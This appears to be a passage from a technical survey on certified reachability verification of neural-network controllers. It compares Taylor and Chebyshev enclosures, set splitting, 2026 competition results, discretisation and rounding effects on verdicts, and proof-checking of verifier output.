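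With any of these shapes, the tool has to replace each curved function with a polynomial and a bound on the error. Most tools use a Taylor expansion, which matches the function closely at the centre of the set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that this expansion can be very inaccurate on a wide set. For their example, 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], the expansion around zero begins 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴, and at x = 1 the terms keep growing. The polynomial of degree 10 gives about −9.4 million there, while the function equals 0.04, and a higher degree increases the error.

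Xie and Alanwar instead fit Chebyshev polynomials to the whole interval. At degree 10, the resulting range is 1.3 times as wide as the true one, compared with 30 million times for Taylor.

Splitting would also fix the Taylor expansion. For this function, an expansion around a centre m works only within a distance of √(m² + 0.04) from m. Cutting [−1, 1] at −0.15 and 0.15 gives three cells that all meet this condition. The narrowest cell has to be in the middle, where the function bends most sharply. Smooth switches between two control modes cause the same problem, so a Taylor-based tool needs its smallest cells around the switching point.

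The advantage was much smaller in closed loops. With polynomials of degree 4, Chebyshev proofs covered starting sets 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as Taylor proofs did. The gains were largest on TORA with sigmoid and tanh networks. There was no gain for plants with polynomial equations or for a ReLU controller, because neither contains the kind of smooth function that gives Chebyshev polynomials their advantage. On two systems, the extra width turned an "unknown" verdict into a proof.

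In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute how close a run from each state can come to failure under the worst possible errors, instead of tracking moving shapes. These values form a function that solves a partial differential equation, and the states where it stays positive are safe. Lin and colleagues argue that the approximations in shape-based tools often prevent a proof. But with a neural controller, they still need a verifier to bound the commands, so their result can also be too cautious.

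### How competitors split in 2026

In the 2026 competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach each decided 11 of the 12 tasks in CLIPPER's test, all except docking. In the CLIPPER paper, CROWN-Reach solved only four of these tasks. The competition uses continuous motion, which CROWN-Reach was built for, and Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its code for discrete steps. CLIPPER did not take part in the competition.

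The competition report also gives the number of starting cells for many of the proofs. Where the table shows only a time, the report mentions no splitting.

| Task | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, first controller | 12 cells, 2.9 s | 240 cells, 66 s | 9 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 225 cells, 67 s | 72 cells, 825 s | undecided |
| Navigation, standard | 640 cells, 135 s | undecided | recursive cuts, 412 s |
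| Navigation, robust | 25 cells, 22 s | 7.6 s | 2.3 s |
| Quadrotor | 1,024 cells, 58 min | undecided | 33 s |

Most of these are fixed grids of starting cells. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach cut each of the three position coordinates into eight pieces and one velocity into two, and left the other coordinates whole. CORA, with no reported splitting, took about a hundredth of the time, so using a better shape to enclose the reachable states helped more here than splitting the starting set into about a thousand cells. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor task only for a starting box a hundred times narrower in each uncertain coordinate.

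The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the standard one was trained on individual states and the robust one on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach needed 640 cells for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, and CORA was 180 times faster on the robust one. Training with verification in mind also made the Lyapunov proofs for the 2D quadrotor much faster.

Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools decided essentially the same tasks as in 2025. Docking remained unsolved, although JuliaReach proved it for half the range of starting velocities. The only reported proof for the cart with a pole came from CORA, and it required shrinking the starting range of every state to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.

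### Which version of the plant

The competition and the CLIPPER paper reach different verdicts on some of the same controllers because they use different versions of the plant. CLIPPER's test replaces continuous motion with Euler steps, as does the six-state quadrotor model that Reach-LP analysed. In the competition, the plant moves continuously and most tools hold each command until the controller issues the next one, though immrax lets the command change continuously too.

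| Task | Euler steps | Continuous motion, held commands | Continuous motion and commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, second and third controllers | fails | proved | proved |
| Single pendulum | fails | proved | fails |
| Airplane | fails | fails | not reported |
| Quadrotor | undecided | proved | not reported |

The TORA failures come from the Euler steps, not the controllers. The cart has a spring and no friction, so without the arm it would keep oscillating with the same amplitude. Each half-second Euler step makes the oscillation 12% larger, which triples it over the ten steps of the test. The arm pushes the cart too weakly to cancel this growth, so no controller could reach the goal in this version of the plant.

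Euler steps can also change the pendulum's verdict. At one corner of the starting set, the pendulum is at 1.175 radians and moving outwards at 0.2 radians per second. It has to be below 1 radian after half a second. If the controller accelerates it inwards at a constant 2.3 radians per second squared, the true final angle is 0.988 radians, which passes. Ten Euler steps give 1.016, which fails, because each step uses the velocity at its start and ignores how the velocity changes during the step.

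A discretised test can also make an unsafe controller look safe. *Closing the Loop* gives a time step of one second for the first TORA controller, which CLIPPER and four other tools certified. With that step and the printed equations, the cart's position after three steps is below −2.4 from every starting state, whatever the controller does, which is outside the limit of ±2. The experiments therefore probably used a different step or differed from the printed equations in some other way, and the paper doesn't show which plant the proofs cover.

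In the competition report, the table of immrax's results marks attitude control as a violation, but the text says that immrax verified the task.

Discrete tools can account for the error of an Euler step because it has a known limit. If a state's acceleration never exceeds M, a step of length δ misplaces the state by at most Mδ²/2. In the pendulum example this is 0.0029 radians per step, and ten steps account for the whole difference between 0.988 and 1.016. CLIPPER already accepts a bounded disturbance at every step, so an engineer could include this error in the disturbance and get a proof that covers the continuous plant at the step times. However, Akinwande and colleagues set the disturbance to zero for most of the tasks.

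Xie and Alanwar also prove their results for a discretised plant, but with a more accurate method, whose error per step shrinks with the fifth power of the step length. They point out that existing software can compute a guaranteed bound on this error and add it to each set. Covering the moments between steps requires another bound of the same kind.

### Rounding and wrong verdicts

Proofs usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, which many networks use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, because the numbers the format can store near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the program subtracts before adding the 1, it gets the correct answer, 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore give different commands because they add the terms in a different order.

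The organisers of VNN-COMP, the verification competition for single networks, had to decide how to judge cases like this. Earlier rounds accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. Ladner and colleagues explain that two tools could therefore give opposite answers and both count as correct, because one would have proved the original property and the other would have found a violation of a slightly stricter one.

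Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that answered "safe" loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against the other tools.

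This makes the judging repeatable, but the standard software rounds too. Suppose the property requires an output of at most 1, and the network's true output never exceeds that, but the software returns 1.0000001 for some input. A tool that correctly proved the property for real numbers would lose points because of a violation that exists only in the rounded network. An engineer might agree with the organisers, since an aircraft also runs a rounded network.

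A competition can expose a false "safe" verdict only if some tool finds a violation, which is unlikely on some benchmarks. The developers of one image benchmark removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. In another benchmark, the same team kept such cases, about 18% of the total, to test for unsound verifiers.

Developers also use sampling to look for errors in their tools. The verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within its computed bounds. Xie and Alanwar compared each certified run with 200,000 simulated ones and found no violations. Such checks can still miss an error that affects only rare inputs.

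ReluVal rounds every bound outwards, which removes rounding errors from the proof itself. PyRAT's developers also describe their tool as sound under rounding on ordinary processors. They don't promise this for graphics processors, which many tools use to bound large numbers of cells at once.

The proof must account separately for rounding errors in the deployed controller. If the controller's command never differs from the exact one by more than 0.001, an engineer can treat the difference as a disturbance and prove that the property holds despite it. This allowance makes little difference when a safety limit leaves plenty of room, as in most practical designs. Someone still has to establish the 0.001 bound for the particular network and the software that runs it.

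### Checking that nothing is missing

Correct bounds are not enough if the partitioner loses a cell, which the 2020 algorithm for the robot arm could do as printed. One safeguard is to prove the partitioning algorithm correct, the approach taken for the verifier VERAPAK. Another is for the verifier to save its cuts and bounds so that a second, much simpler program can check them. For a single network, the checker would have four tasks.

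1. Confirm that the first cell contains the whole input set.
2. For every cut, confirm that the pieces together cover the cell they replace.
3. Recompute the bound on each final cell, with outward rounding.
4. Confirm that each bound satisfies the property.

The checker could ignore how the partitioner chose its cuts and compute bounds only for the final cells. It could also reuse the slopes the verifier found. CLIPPER takes 50 rounds of optimisation to find good slopes for its lines, but a line of any slope is valid once it clears the grid values, so the checker would need only one pass.

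Splitting at a later time step also requires the pieces to cover every state that a run can reach at that step. The checker would therefore have to verify the sets for the earlier steps first, using the plant's equations and the step length. A correct checker would have rejected the proof for the first TORA controller if given the printed step length of one second.
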